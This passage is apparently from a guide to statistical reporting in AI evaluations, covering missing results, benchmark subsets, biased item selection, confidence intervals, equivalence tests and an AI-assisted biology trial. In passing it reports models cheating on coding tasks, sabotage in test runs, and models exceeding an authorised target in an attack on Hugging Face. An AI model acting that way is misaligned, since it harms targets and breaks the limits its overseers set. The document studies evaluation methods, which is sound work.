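Refusals count as missing data when they prevent the situation being tested. Suppose testers want to know how often a model cheats on difficult programming tasks, and it declines a fifth of them. Those runs don't show what the model does once it starts work, and counting them as honest would lower the cheating rate by a fifth.

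### Bounds for missing results

Testers who can't recover missing results can still calculate how much those results could change the compliance rate. If they drew *N* requests, scored *n* of them, and found that the model complied with *k*, the rate for the full set must lie between *k*/*N* and (*k* + *N* − *n*)/*N*. The lower limit assumes that the model complied with none of the unscored requests, and the upper limit assumes that it complied with all of them.

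For Model X, *k* is 3, *n* is 200 and *N* is 212. The card reports 1.5%, but the rate over all 212 requests could be anywhere from 1.4% (3/212) to 7.1% (15/212). Its predecessor complied with 8 of 200. If the same 12 requests are missing for both models, and the new model complied with at least six more of them than the old one did, the new model has the worse record. That may be unlikely, but readers can't rule it out from a card that gives only the percentages.

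These limits account only for the missing results, and a confidence interval is needed to account for chance. *DFAH-Bench* (2026), a test of financial agents, reports both. The researchers set aside six of 97 tasks for development, drew 90 of the remaining 91, and ran each task three times in each of three setups, for 810 runs. Only 77 tasks had complete results for the two setups they most wanted to compare. They reported the difference on those 77 with a confidence interval, and separately calculated how much the missing results could change it. In a smaller exploratory comparison, the ranking of the three setups stayed the same whatever the missing results might have been.

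Upper and lower limits for unscorable runs require a record of what testers planned to run. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) checked every summary against a list of 1,080 planned runs, with separate labels for runs that failed, broke down, never started or did not apply. The researchers planned to report limits for any runs still unscorable after a rerun, but there were none.

### Re-executing 312 patches

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, October 2026) is a good example of the whole procedure. The researchers studied SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark on which agents submit patches (changes to a program) and software tests whether the patches work. The grader has an offline option, and the researchers wanted to know whether switching it on would reject good patches that need to download a component during grading.

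They drew 312 patches that the official grader had accepted and lost 31 of them:

- 9 belonged to tasks that did not qualify, for example because the benchmark's own reference solution failed.
- 11 belonged to tasks on which the control runs did not finish.
- 11 failed to repeat their official pass even under conditions meant to imitate the original grader.

The offline grader accepted all 281 that remained. Before collecting the data, Ding and colleagues had set 3% as the loss rate that would support their hypothesis, so the observed rate of 0% counted against it. They had also registered a second analysis that treats unresolved patches on qualifying tasks as losses. This analysis counts the last 11 patches on the list as losses and gives a rate of 3.90% after adjusting for each patch's chance of selection. Counting all 31 as losses would give 9.9% without the adjustment. The missing results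 alone could therefore push the rate past 3%, and the researchers write that their negative result gives no assurance of safety.

Even 281 is too large a denominator, because the offline option changed the setup only for patches in the programming language Go, and 59 of the 281 were in Go. The other 222 faced identical conditions with and without the option, so they could hardly have shown an effect. Another 13 Go patches were among the 31 lost. If all 13 were rejections, the rate among Go patches would be 13 of 72, or 18%.

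One debatable exclusion is a Go task whose reference solution passed under normal conditions but failed offline. Ding and colleagues set the task aside because the offline grader could not mark any solution to it fairly. But the offline grader caused that problem, so the exclusion is a little like dropping patients from a drug trial because the drug made them too ill to continue. Readers can debate this only because the paper reports the case instead of starting its count at 281 patches.

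### Items, runs, scenarios and models

The Go patches show that a large denominator can contain few informative cases. A count of runs can mislead in a similar way when a report doesn't explain how the runs are grouped. If an evaluation tests four models in ten scenarios, with 20 wordings of each scenario and five runs per wording, it has 4,000 runs. If 40 of them contain sabotage, the rate is 1%. But all 40 might come from one model in one scenario, where it committed sabotage in 40 of 100 runs. It would then be true that sabotage occurred in 1% of runs, in one scenario in ten, in one model in four, and 40% of the time in one situation, but readers would react to these descriptions quite differently.

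Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which the model tried to build working attacks from 50 categories of crash in the Firefox browser. It started from each category five times, for a total of 250 runs. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, even when the model had started from a different crash. The success rate shows that the model could reliably spot and exploit two very useful bugs, but it is little evidence of how many others the model could exploit. Anthropic therefore removed those two bugs and ran the test again. Across both versions of the test, the model used four distinct bugs.

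Anthropic reports its results on ExploitBench, a similar test with 41 environments, as both the best of three runs in each environment and the average over all runs, so readers know how it combined the runs.

### Subsets of known benchmarks

Developers sometimes leave out part of a public benchmark and still use its name. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real projects. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) reports a score of 74.9%, with a note that the score excludes 23 problems that did not run reliably on the company's computers. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1*, published the same month, reports a score of 74.5% on all 500 and states that OpenAI's scores cover only 477.

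GPT-5's score corresponds to about 357 problems solved. On the full set of 500, it could have scored anywhere from 71.5% to 76.1%. It would have needed to solve 16 of the 23 omitted problems to stay ahead of Opus 4.1. It probably would have done so if they were as easy as the rest, but the omission is large enough that it could reverse a lead of 0.4 percentage points.

OpenAI's reason for dropping the 23 problems seems genuine, and outsiders can check it because the company named them all. When Ding and colleagues reran 1,929 old results from SWE-bench Verified, only two gave unstable verdicts, both on the same dropped problem. Regrading the old logs changed the verdict in seven cases, all on another dropped problem.

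Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also estimates how much its omissions affect scores. Epoch drops 16 problems, which could change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points. It expects a much smaller change in practice because models had solved 11 of the 16 in at least one earlier run. Omitting all 16 would have changed a published GPT-5 Mini score from 59.9% to 59.8%.

Even small omissions matter when models' scores are close. By September 2026, the top three scores on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard were 97.0%, 96.4% and 96.2%. On a 500-problem test, first and second place were three problems apart, and second and third were one problem apart, so leaving out 23 problems could easily change their order.

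Choosing a subset of problems at random is safer than dropping those that fail to run, because a random draw does not favour problems that suit a particular company's computers. Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini* uses 50 random problems to save money. Its score is less precise because each problem is worth two percentage points.

The Mythos Preview card reports that Anthropic ran only 35 of the 40 hacking challenges in Cybench because of "infrastructural constraints". The model solved each of the 35 in all ten attempts. If it had failed the other five, its score on the full set would have been 87.5%. That would not have changed Anthropic's conclusion, since the company already considered the benchmark too easy to be informative. The same omission would matter more for a weaker model. A developer might cite a score of 40% on 35 challenges as evidence of limited skill, when the model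 would have scored 47.5% on the full set if it had solved the other five.

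## How the choice of items, models and settings shapes a result

A developer can account for every item and run and still influence the score through what it decides to test. It chooses the items, the model version, the settings and safeguards, and the people or earlier models used for comparison. The corresponding choices in a clinical trial are the eligibility rules, the treatment, its delivery and the control group.

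### Items that earlier models failed

When models get nearly everything right on a test, developers often replace it with a harder one. An obvious way to build the new test is to collect items that models got wrong. Comparisons based on it can mislead even if everyone acts in good faith.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 items. In one run it fails about 50 of them, and the testers keep those 50 as a new test, on which the model's recorded score is 0%. If the testers run the same model again, it will solve about 25 of the 50, a score of 50%. The score rises because the first run selected items on which the model was unlucky; its ability has not changed, and the new test is no harder than the old one. A successor with the same ability would also score about 50%, which would look like a huge improvement compared with the recorded 0%.

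Doctors know this problem as regression to the mean. Patients who enter a trial because of one high blood pressure reading tend to have a lower reading next time, whether or not the drug works. The control group is selected by the same rule, so its readings fall too, and researchers can subtract that fall. Evaluators can make a similar correction by running the old model again on the new items and ignoring the runs used to select them.

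When a test is built from items an old model failed, rerunning that model corrects for the items it failed by chance, but the test still targets its real weaknesses. Suppose an old model and a new one each reliably fail 20 of 100 items, with only four items failed by both. Each scores 80% on the full set. On a test made from the old model's 20 failures, the old model scores 0% on every run, and the new one scores 80%.

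OpenAI's Production Benchmarks, which the company built around cases its models handled badly, have this second problem. In its GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI warns that error rates on these benchmarks do not represent normal traffic. The warning is fair, but the difference between an old and a new model's scores is no more representative, and readers are more likely to rely on that difference.

The same caution applies to a test that OpenAI based on a July 2026 incident in which its models attacked Hugging Face, another AI company (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*). According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and the newer GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Checking whether a known failure recurs is reasonable, but a test modelled on an old failure favours the newer model and provides little evidence about failures that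 nobody has seen yet. Six days after publishing the Astra system card, OpenAI amended it to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training and to add that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Some benchmark builders select items using the answers of several models instead of one model's failures. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows why this can still penalise the models used for selection. Suppose the builders use four models and keep an item if fewer than half of them solve it. When exactly one of the other three solves an item, the builders keep it if the fourth model fails and drop it if the fourth model succeeds. The fourth model's effect on selection can therefore never raise its own score on the finished test, as long as the testers score the same answers that the builders used to select items.

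When a panel of models filters the questions, the bias against those models seems modest if the panel is varied. On BigCodeBench, a coding benchmark, Li found that the voters were still penalized when they answered in another prompt format. Filling half the panel with one family of models also put that family's other members at a slight disadvantage. On the questions that survived the filter for MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test, Li did not establish any reversal in rank among the voters and models unrelated to them. A single model makes a worse filter. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that filtering with one model made tests harder for every model, but could make them unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filter.

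*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of simple questions, avoided the most direct problem because none of the 18 models in its main results had been used to select the items. But an original question qualified if any of five models made at least one error in four attempts. If each model solves a question 95% of the time, the chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts is 64%. A question can therefore qualify as one that models fail even when they nearly always get it right.

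A harder replacement test is still useful for finding weaknesses. To support a claim that a new model is safer, the test's builders should choose items without using either model's answers, or collect failures from both models. Publishing scores on both the full pool and the hard subset would also show how much of the gap between the models came from the selection.

### The tested model and the released model

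In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download. A version of one of them, Maverick, also appeared on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. This version was tuned for chat, and Meta labelled it "experimental". Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the label was correct, but that readers had no indication that the results came from a different version from the one they could download.

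The organisers apologised, changed their policy and ranked the released version, which placed below GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had also tried 27 private variants on the leaderboard before the release, which raises the separate problem of picking the best of many scores.

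Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, said rumours that the company had trained Llama 4 on test questions were "simply not true", in a post quoted in ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Forlini describes the denial more broadly, as covering the use of an internal version, although Meta had acknowledged to The Verge that the entry was a chat-optimised one. In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying that the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results". His account contradicts the broader denial but not Al-Dahle's, since a company can swap models between tests without training any of them on the questions.

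Mismatches between the tested and released models also occur in safety reports, even when no one is chasing a high score. In December 2024, Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* that OpenAI's system card mostly did not cover tests of the version of o1 that customers received. Developers test early versions because they have to finish testing before the release date. McCaslin and colleagues note that these versions are often less capable than the final one, so a reassuring score may come from a weaker model. To earn full credit under STREAM, a developer that tests only an earlier version must estimate how much its capabilities differ from the released model's.

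McCaslin and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without safeguards. Tests with safeguards show how the released product behaves and how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. Tests without safeguards approximate what an attacker could get by bypassing them.

The version with safeguards sometimes scores higher than the version without them, as it did on two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's o1 card. This may be because the extra training that removes refusals also damages other abilities. To support a claim about the most a model can do, a developer should therefore test both versions and use the higher score.

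### Settings and safeguards during the test

The Virology Capabilities Test shows how much the answer format can matter. For its o3 system card, OpenAI used a version in which the model picks a single correct answer. o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%, so o3 appeared to have made no progress. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder format in which the model must identify every correct answer. Reed and colleagues report that o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44% in that format.

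Guessing explains part of the difference in difficulty. With five options, a blind guess is right one time in five if the question has a single answer, but only about one time in 30 if any combination of options might be correct. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier format may have reached its ceiling and so could no longer distinguish between the two models, although a reader would be unlikely to suspect a ceiling at 59%.

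Format may not be the whole explanation, because OpenAI used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one. OpenAI did nothing improper, since it named the format in the card and SecureBio published its recommendation only later. The expert average of about 22% comes from the harder format, in which o3 beat the experts by 22 points. Comparing that average with OpenAI's 59% makes the lead look like 37 points. Either way, o3 outscored the experts, but only SecureBio's results show it improving on o1.

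Reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long a model works before answering, can change which model scores higher. Kelly and colleagues grouped their questions into sets of four similar ones and measured how reliably a model got all four right in four attempts each. At the highest setting, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 92.4% and the older GPT-6 Astra 83.4%. At low effort, the older model's score fell by 2.5 percentage points and the newer model's by at least 18, which put the older model ahead by more than six points.

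A scaffold can have an even larger effect. According to Forlini, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games, with a particularly powerful scaffold and 63% with the standard one. OpenAI also published a cybersecurity score of 11.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol at a reasoning level that customers could not buy. The corresponding score had been 5.5%.

OpenAI's announcement of Astra gives the model's maximum scores across effort settings. This makes sense for a dangerous skill, since an attacker will choose whatever setting works best. For harmful behaviour, readers need both the rate at the settings most customers use and the worst rate the testers found, because a developer reporting only the "best" result could take that to mean the lowest rate of misbehaviour.

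Reports need to describe safeguards with the same care. System prompts alone produced the elevenfold difference in Fable 5.1's rate of harmful responses, and other safeguards, such as content filters, may matter as much. When OpenAI compared Sol and Astra after the Hugging Face incident, it said that Sol ran without production safeguards but did not say in the same sentence whether Astra did too. If Astra had them, the gap between 48% and 0% would partly measure the effect of the safeguards. A developer that follows STREAM has to list the active safeguards and state whether, and how hard, testers tried to bypass them.

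### People as the comparison

"Better than human experts" depends on which experts took the test, how hard they tried and what they were allowed to use. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes all three in unusual detail for a set of biology tasks. The researchers recruited people with a PhD in a relevant field or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming. Participants had up to five hours per task and earned $200 for each one they finished, provided they made a reasonable effort. The researchers used screenshots and comparisons with model answers to check that nobody had used AI.

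On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts averaged 0.33 on the first task (12 people), 0.22 on the second (13) and 0.20 on the third (9). Every model score in the paper is higher than the expert average for that task. The abstract's claim that all models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks is too strong, because three of the eight models refused every attempt at the second task and have no score on it.

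The averages also describe hardly any of the individual experts. On the first task, the model Kimi K2.5 scored 0.75, more than twice the expert average, but ranked only at the 58th percentile of the experts, so five of the 12 must have scored about 0.75 or better. Those five earned nearly all of the group's points, and the other seven scored close to zero. A model that beats this average may still do worse than an expert who can complete the task.

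Liu and colleagues suspect that the format lowered their experts' performance. Participants had to submit computer code, although biologists would normally do two of the tasks with dedicated design software or by hand. Early feedback might also have helped them divide their time better on later tasks. A weak baseline makes a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution. An exceptionally strong baseline can falsely reassure readers that the model is "below expert level".

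Other researchers define the human standard differently. In *Soohak* (2026), a benchmark of advanced mathematics, five teams ranging from Olympiad medallists to published mathematicians attempted 79 problems. The paper reports each team's score and the number of problems that at least one team solved, a much higher bar that only one model cleared. It also warns that a time limit for people is not comparable to a limit on the length of a model's output. The human baseline in *ARFBench* (2026), a test about software failures, comes from four researchers at a single company, two of them specialists in the subject, who answered a random quarter of the questions.

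Paying participants for correct answers seems to improve their accuracy, though perhaps not by much. In pilot studies for *ChatBench* (2025), which compares people working with and without a chatbot, average accuracy was higher with such a reward in 19 of 27 comparisons, but the researchers describe the improvement as small. The participants were online workers answering short questions, so the result may not apply to specialists who spend five hours on one task.

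The choice of questions can raise human scores, just as it can lower model scores. Kelly and colleagues had four people attempt each of 315 questions, and 80.3% of the answers were right. They then kept only the 251 questions that at least three of the four people had answered correctly, and removed another 115 after quality checks. Human accuracy on the final 136 was 90.8%. The three-out-of-four rule ensured that it could not fall below 75%. The rule also explains the entire rise, because accuracy was already 90.8% on the 251 questions, before the quality checks. The filter suits a test of things that people find easy, but a new group of people would probably score somewhat lower on the same questions.

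### What to write about each choice

For Model X, a few sentences would cover all four choices. With its predecessor as Model W, and invented details, they might read:

- Items: "We drew 212 requests at random from 240 eligible ones and did not use any model's earlier answers to choose them." If the developer did use them, it could write: "We kept requests that Model W had answered unsafely at least once in five runs. Model W's score comes from new runs, and we also give both models' scores on all 240 requests."
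- Model version: "We tested the version that we released on 4 May, and the same model without refusal training. The released version complied with 3 of 200 requests and the other with 171."
- Settings and safeguards: "Both Model X and Model W ran with our website's system prompt, at medium reasoning effort, without tools and with content filters off. At high effort, Model X complied with 5 of the 200."
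- Comparison with an earlier model: "We ran Model W in the same week as Model X, on the same requests and with the same grader."
- Comparison with people, for a capability test: "Twelve virologists with PhDs, recruited through a professional society, answered the same questions in the same format. They could search the internet but not use AI, and we paid them $80 an hour plus a bonus for each correct answer. Their average was 41%, and individual scores ranged from 18% to 70%."

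## Uncertainty, zero counts and claims of no difference

Suppose the developer of Model X drew its 200 requests at random, lost none of them and tested Model W, the predecessor, in the same way. Model X complied with 3 requests and Model W with 8. Another 200 requests from the same source would probably have given different counts, so readers need to know how much of the difference could be due to chance.

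### From a count to an interval

Score each request 1 if the model complies and 0 if it does not, and let *p* be the model's true compliance rate over all requests of this kind. A single score then has an average of *p* and a variance (the average squared distance from that average) of *p*(1 − *p*). The variances of independent scores add up, so the total over *n* requests has a variance of *np*(1 − *p*). Dividing the total by *n* turns it into a rate and divides the variance by *n*². The square root of what remains is the standard error, the typical distance between the observed rate and the true one:

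SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*) / *n* )

For Model X, the standard error is √(0.015 × 0.985 / 200), or 0.86 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that it would contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the test. The usual method takes 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed rate, which here gives −0.2% to 3.2%. The lower limit is impossible because a compliance rate can't be negative. The method relies on a bell-curve approximation that works badly for counts as small as three.

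An exact binomial interval avoids the approximation. For Model X, which complied 3 times in 200, the upper limit is the true rate at which 3 or fewer compliances would happen 2.5% of the time, and the lower limit is the rate at which 3 or more would happen 2.5% of the time. The interval is 0.3% to 4.3% for Model X and 1.7% to 7.7% for Model W.

Two rates can differ even when their intervals overlap, as these do, so the gap needs its own test. The two models complied 11 times in total. If they were equally safe, each of the 11 would be about as likely to come from one as from the other, and 11 coin tosses split 8 to 3 or more unevenly about 23% of the time. Fisher's exact test, a more precise version of this calculation, gives a p-value of 22%. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal, and researchers usually want it below 5%.

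A method suited to small counts gives a 95% interval for the improvement of −0.9 to 6.3 percentage points, so Model X may be much safer than Model W or very slightly less safe. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 4.0% to 1.5%, the developer would need about 670 requests per model.

### Related items and repeated runs

These calculations assume that the scores are independent. Suppose the developer ran each request ten times and Model X complied with the same three requests every time. The developer could report 30 compliances in 2,000 runs, and the exact formula would give an interval of 1.0% to 2.1%. But the extra runs contain no information about requests outside the original 200, so the interval should still be 0.3% to 4.3%.

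*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out how to handle this and two related problems, mostly with methods from other experimental sciences. For repeated runs, testers should average the runs of each item and then calculate the standard error from those averages. When a model's answers vary, repeating runs reduces the variance of the score, but only up to a limit. In one of Miller's examples, two runs per item cut the variance by a third compared with one run, and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two thirds.

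Related items cause the same trouble. Many tests contain several questions about one passage, or one request in several wordings, and a model that fails one of them will probably fail the others. The clustered standard error adds a term for this:

SE(clustered) = √( SE² + (1/*n*²) Σ (*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*s*ⱼ − *s̄*) )

Here *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ are the scores of two different items in the same group, *s̄* is the overall average, and the sum covers every such pair in both orders. If scores within a group tend to rise and fall together, the products are mostly positive and the error grows. If the scores are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

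If Model X's 200 requests were really 40 requests in five wordings each, and all three compliances were responses to wordings of one request, the standard error would rise from 0.86 to 1.48 percentage points. Miller found in real data from Anthropic's models that clustering roughly tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions per passage and nearly doubled it on a set of mathematics questions translated into several languages. The Firefox test in the Mythos Preview card is an extreme case of clustering, because almost every success relied on the same two bugs.

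Comparing two models on the same items has the opposite effect and usually makes the result more precise. Models tend to find the same items hard, so part of the luck in the choice of items affects both scores equally and drops out of the difference. If *r* is the correlation between the two models' scores, the paired standard error is:

SE(paired) = √( SE_X² + SE_W² − 2*r* · SE_X · SE_W )

A worked example in Miller's paper understates how much pairing reduces variance. For two models with equally variable scores and a correlation of 0.5, Miller writes that pairing cuts the variance by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but the paper's own formula gives 1/12, a cut of half. The same error affects the paper's advice that a test needs about 969 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. The corrected figure is about 730.

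Pairing helps for Model X, but not enough to establish a difference. Only requests on which the two models behaved differently are evidence of which is safer. In the most favourable case, Model X's three compliances are all among Model W's eight, leaving five requests on which only Model W complied. Five coin tosses all land on the same side about 6% of the time, so the result still misses the 5% threshold. The paired formula gives an improvement of 0.3 to 4.7 points, which excludes zero, but it relies on the same bell-curve approximation as before, and the exact calculation is safer with only five informative requests.

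Readers can't do any of this from two percentages. They need to know how many requests both models complied with and how many only one did, which a paper could report in one line.

Official guidance has since adopted parts of this approach. *Best Practice* (2026), issued by nine countries and the European Union through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to run each item several times, report standard errors or intervals and, where possible, use a power analysis to choose the number of items. Some testers try to remove the variation between runs by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls randomness. *Best Practice* points out that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, and Miller advises against lowering it because doing so changes the behaviour under test.

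NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement of a longer technical document, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in a test, from generalised accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. Estimates of generalised accuracy are always less certain because they also depend on which questions were chosen for the test. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. In the example with ten identical runs, Model X's rate on those 200 requests is known to be 1.5%. But a claim that a model is safe concerns requests that nobody has tested, so it needs the wider interval. Even that interval is too narrow if attackers choose requests unlike the ones in the test.

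### When nothing went wrong

If a model complies with none of *n* requests, the standard error formula gives zero, as if the result were certain. A better method is to ask how high the true rate could be before a clean record became implausible. A model with a true rate of *p* gets through *n* independent requests without complying with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound:

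*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With zero events in 200 requests, the 95% upper bound is 1.5%, which happens to be the rate observed for Model X. With zero in 20 requests, it is 14%. A system card that reports "0%" without a denominator could be describing either result. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent runs with zero events.

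Solving the same equation for *n* gives the number of clean runs needed to support a claim. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, apply it to training. Developers often repeat a training procedure on new data or with new random numbers, and some repetitions produce a model that misses a required score. They surveyed model cards for 300 models and found none that reported how often this happens. They propose that developers fix a tolerable failure rate and a confidence level in advance, then count failures. For a 5% failure rate and 95% confidence, the number of runs *N* must satisfy 0.95ᴺ ≤ 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *N* ≥ 2.996 / 0.0513 = 58.4, so the developer needs 59 clean runs.

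| Failure rate to rule out | Confidence | Runs needed, all clean |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 22 |
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |

Choi and colleagues count training runs, but the arithmetic is the same for independent test items. The numbers are minimums, and if even one run fails, the claim needs more runs. A procedure whose true failure rate is 1% has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 59 runs, so a developer who plans exactly 59 will often fail to prove a true claim.

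In one of their examples, a procedure failed in 3 of 59 runs, about 5%, against a tolerance of 10%. The upper bound on the failure rate was 11%, so the verdict was "not established". This means that 59 runs were too few to show that the failure rate was within the tolerance, not that the procedure fails too often.

### "No significant difference"

Safety reports often need to show that something is absent, for example, that a new model gives attackers no more help than the old one or an internet search does. Finding no significant difference is not enough to show this. The test of Models X and W found no significant difference, but the interval included an improvement of six points.

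A small enough study will almost never find a statistically significant difference. Anthropic compared two teams with three others, and a pass-or-fail outcome could not have been significant with so few teams. Even if both teams in the first group had passed and all three in the second had failed, the p-value would have been 10%, because there are only ten ways to choose two teams out of five. Treating a non-significant result as evidence of safety therefore gives developers an incentive to test fewer people.

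Stricter significance thresholds, such as the 0.005 in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, reduce false alarms but make it easier to miss a real increase in risk. The paper's emphasis on effect sizes with confidence intervals rather than a yes-or-no verdict is more helpful for safety claims because the interval shows how large a missed effect could be.

### Testing for equivalence

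Drug researchers face this problem when a new drug is cheaper or gentler than an old one and they want to show that it works about as well. An equivalence test asks whether the difference lies within a margin in both directions. A non-inferiority test asks only whether the new drug is worse by more than the margin. An uplift study can use the one-sided version, since only an increase in dangerous success is worrying. It would go like this:

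1. Choose one main measure, such as the success rate with AI minus the success rate without it.
2. Set the margin, which is the largest increase that would still not matter, and publish the reasons for it.
3. Calculate how many people the study needs if AI truly makes no difference. If 6.6% succeed without AI and the margin is five points, a 90% chance of passing takes about 420 people per group. A ten-point margin takes about 106.
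4. Run the study and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. Researchers often use a 90% interval, which leaves a 5% chance of error at each end, but a 95% interval is more cautious.
5. Compare the interval with the margin. If the whole interval lies below it, the study has shown that any increase is smaller than the margin. If the whole interval lies above it, the study has shown a larger increase. If the interval contains the margin, the study is inconclusive.

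For full equivalence, the interval must also lie above the negative of that margin. A statistically significant difference can still pass, because a very large study may detect an increase too small to matter.

This reverses the incentive to run a small study. A small study has a wide interval and will probably fail, so a developer that wants to claim "no meaningful uplift" has to test enough people.

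The margin needs to be set in advance because someone who has seen the result can easily find reasons to choose a margin that fits it. The interval for Model X's compliance rate minus Model W's runs from −6.3 to 0.9 points. The developer could therefore claim that Model X is no less safe than its predecessor with a margin of one point, but not with a margin of half a point.

A claim of no "meaningful" uplift already implies a limit on how much uplift is tolerable, and nobody can dispute that limit unless the developer states it. A developer might object that nobody knows what the limit should be, since it depends on how many people would try to build a weapon and how much harm each success would do. No company wants to publish a number of acceptable extra successes, either. Choi and colleagues treat their tolerance as a value judgement and ask developers to record who chose it and who accepted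 the risk. The same record would suit a margin for uplift, particularly if someone other than the developer had to accept the margin.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 access to chatbots and the internet and 76 access to the internet only. The chatbots were the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous questions. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks on five tasks that together model the making of a virus. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who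 had used AI. The Frontier Model Forum helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) did so. The difference is −1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −9.9 to 6.9. The 25 participants who left early or missed too many sessions were counted as not completing the tasks.

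Results on the separate tasks looked somewhat better for AI:

- In cell culture, 68.8% of the chatbot group succeeded and 55.3% of the internet group. The interval for this difference of 13.6 points ran from −1.8 to 28.1.
- Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was 17.2 points and significant (p = 0.025), before any correction for the number of tests.
- The chatbot group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of these differences was significant among all participants.
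- A larger share of the chatbot group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined the five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The model uses more of the data than the main outcome does, but it assumes that AI has similar effects on different tasks.

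The researchers designed the trial to show that AI helps and set no equivalence margin. The result on the main outcome makes an increase of more than about seven percentage points unlikely, but the interval still just includes a doubling of the success rate, from 6.6% to 13.2%. The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

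Hong and colleagues conclude that the models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures, but whether that is right depends on a margin they do not state. The trial would have supported the conclusion with a margin of ten percentage points and been inconclusive with a margin of five. Ten points might have seemed reasonable beforehand, when the researchers expected nearly a fifth of the internet group to succeed. Only 6.6% did, so a ten-point margin would treat even a 2.5-fold increase in the success rate as no meaningful uplift. A margin for a rare outcome should therefore limit the ratio between the groups as well as the difference. If the limit had been a 50% increase, this trial would also have been inconclusive, because its interval for the ratio reaches 2.6.

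The result also applies only to the people, tasks and models in the trial. Participants got four hours of training in using chatbots, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for help. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the trial as a worst-case estimate. The trial is even weaker evidence about the models in the 2026 system cards, or about attackers who already have some training.

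## Multiple comparisons and the best of many scores

The p-value of 22% for Models X and W holds only for a single comparison chosen in advance. A system card may contain hundreds of comparisons, and a few will look impressive by chance. This can happen when the developer tests many outcomes, reports the best score from many prompts, settings or model versions, or publishes only some of the many evaluations it runs. Statisticians have well-tested corrections for many outcomes and newer, rougher ones for the best of many scores, but they can do little about results the developer never mentions.

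### Many outcomes

At the 5% level, a test gives a false positive one time in 20 when there is no real effect. Twenty such tests, if independent, give one false positive on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

Corrections limit one of two error rates. The family-wise error rate is the chance of even one false alarm in a set of tests, called a family. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant. For a family of *m* tests, the usual methods work like this:

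- Bonferroni divides 5% by *m* and accepts only p-values at or below the result. It controls the family-wise error rate.
- Holm sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/*m*, the next with 5%/(*m* − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. It controls the same rate and never finds less than Bonferroni.
- Benjamini–Hochberg compares the *k*-th smallest p-value with *k* × 5%/*m*. It finds the largest *k* that passes and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. It controls the false discovery rate.

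Suppose Model X complied more often than Model W in six categories of harmful request. The table shows invented p-values and each method's limit, with a tick where the result passes.
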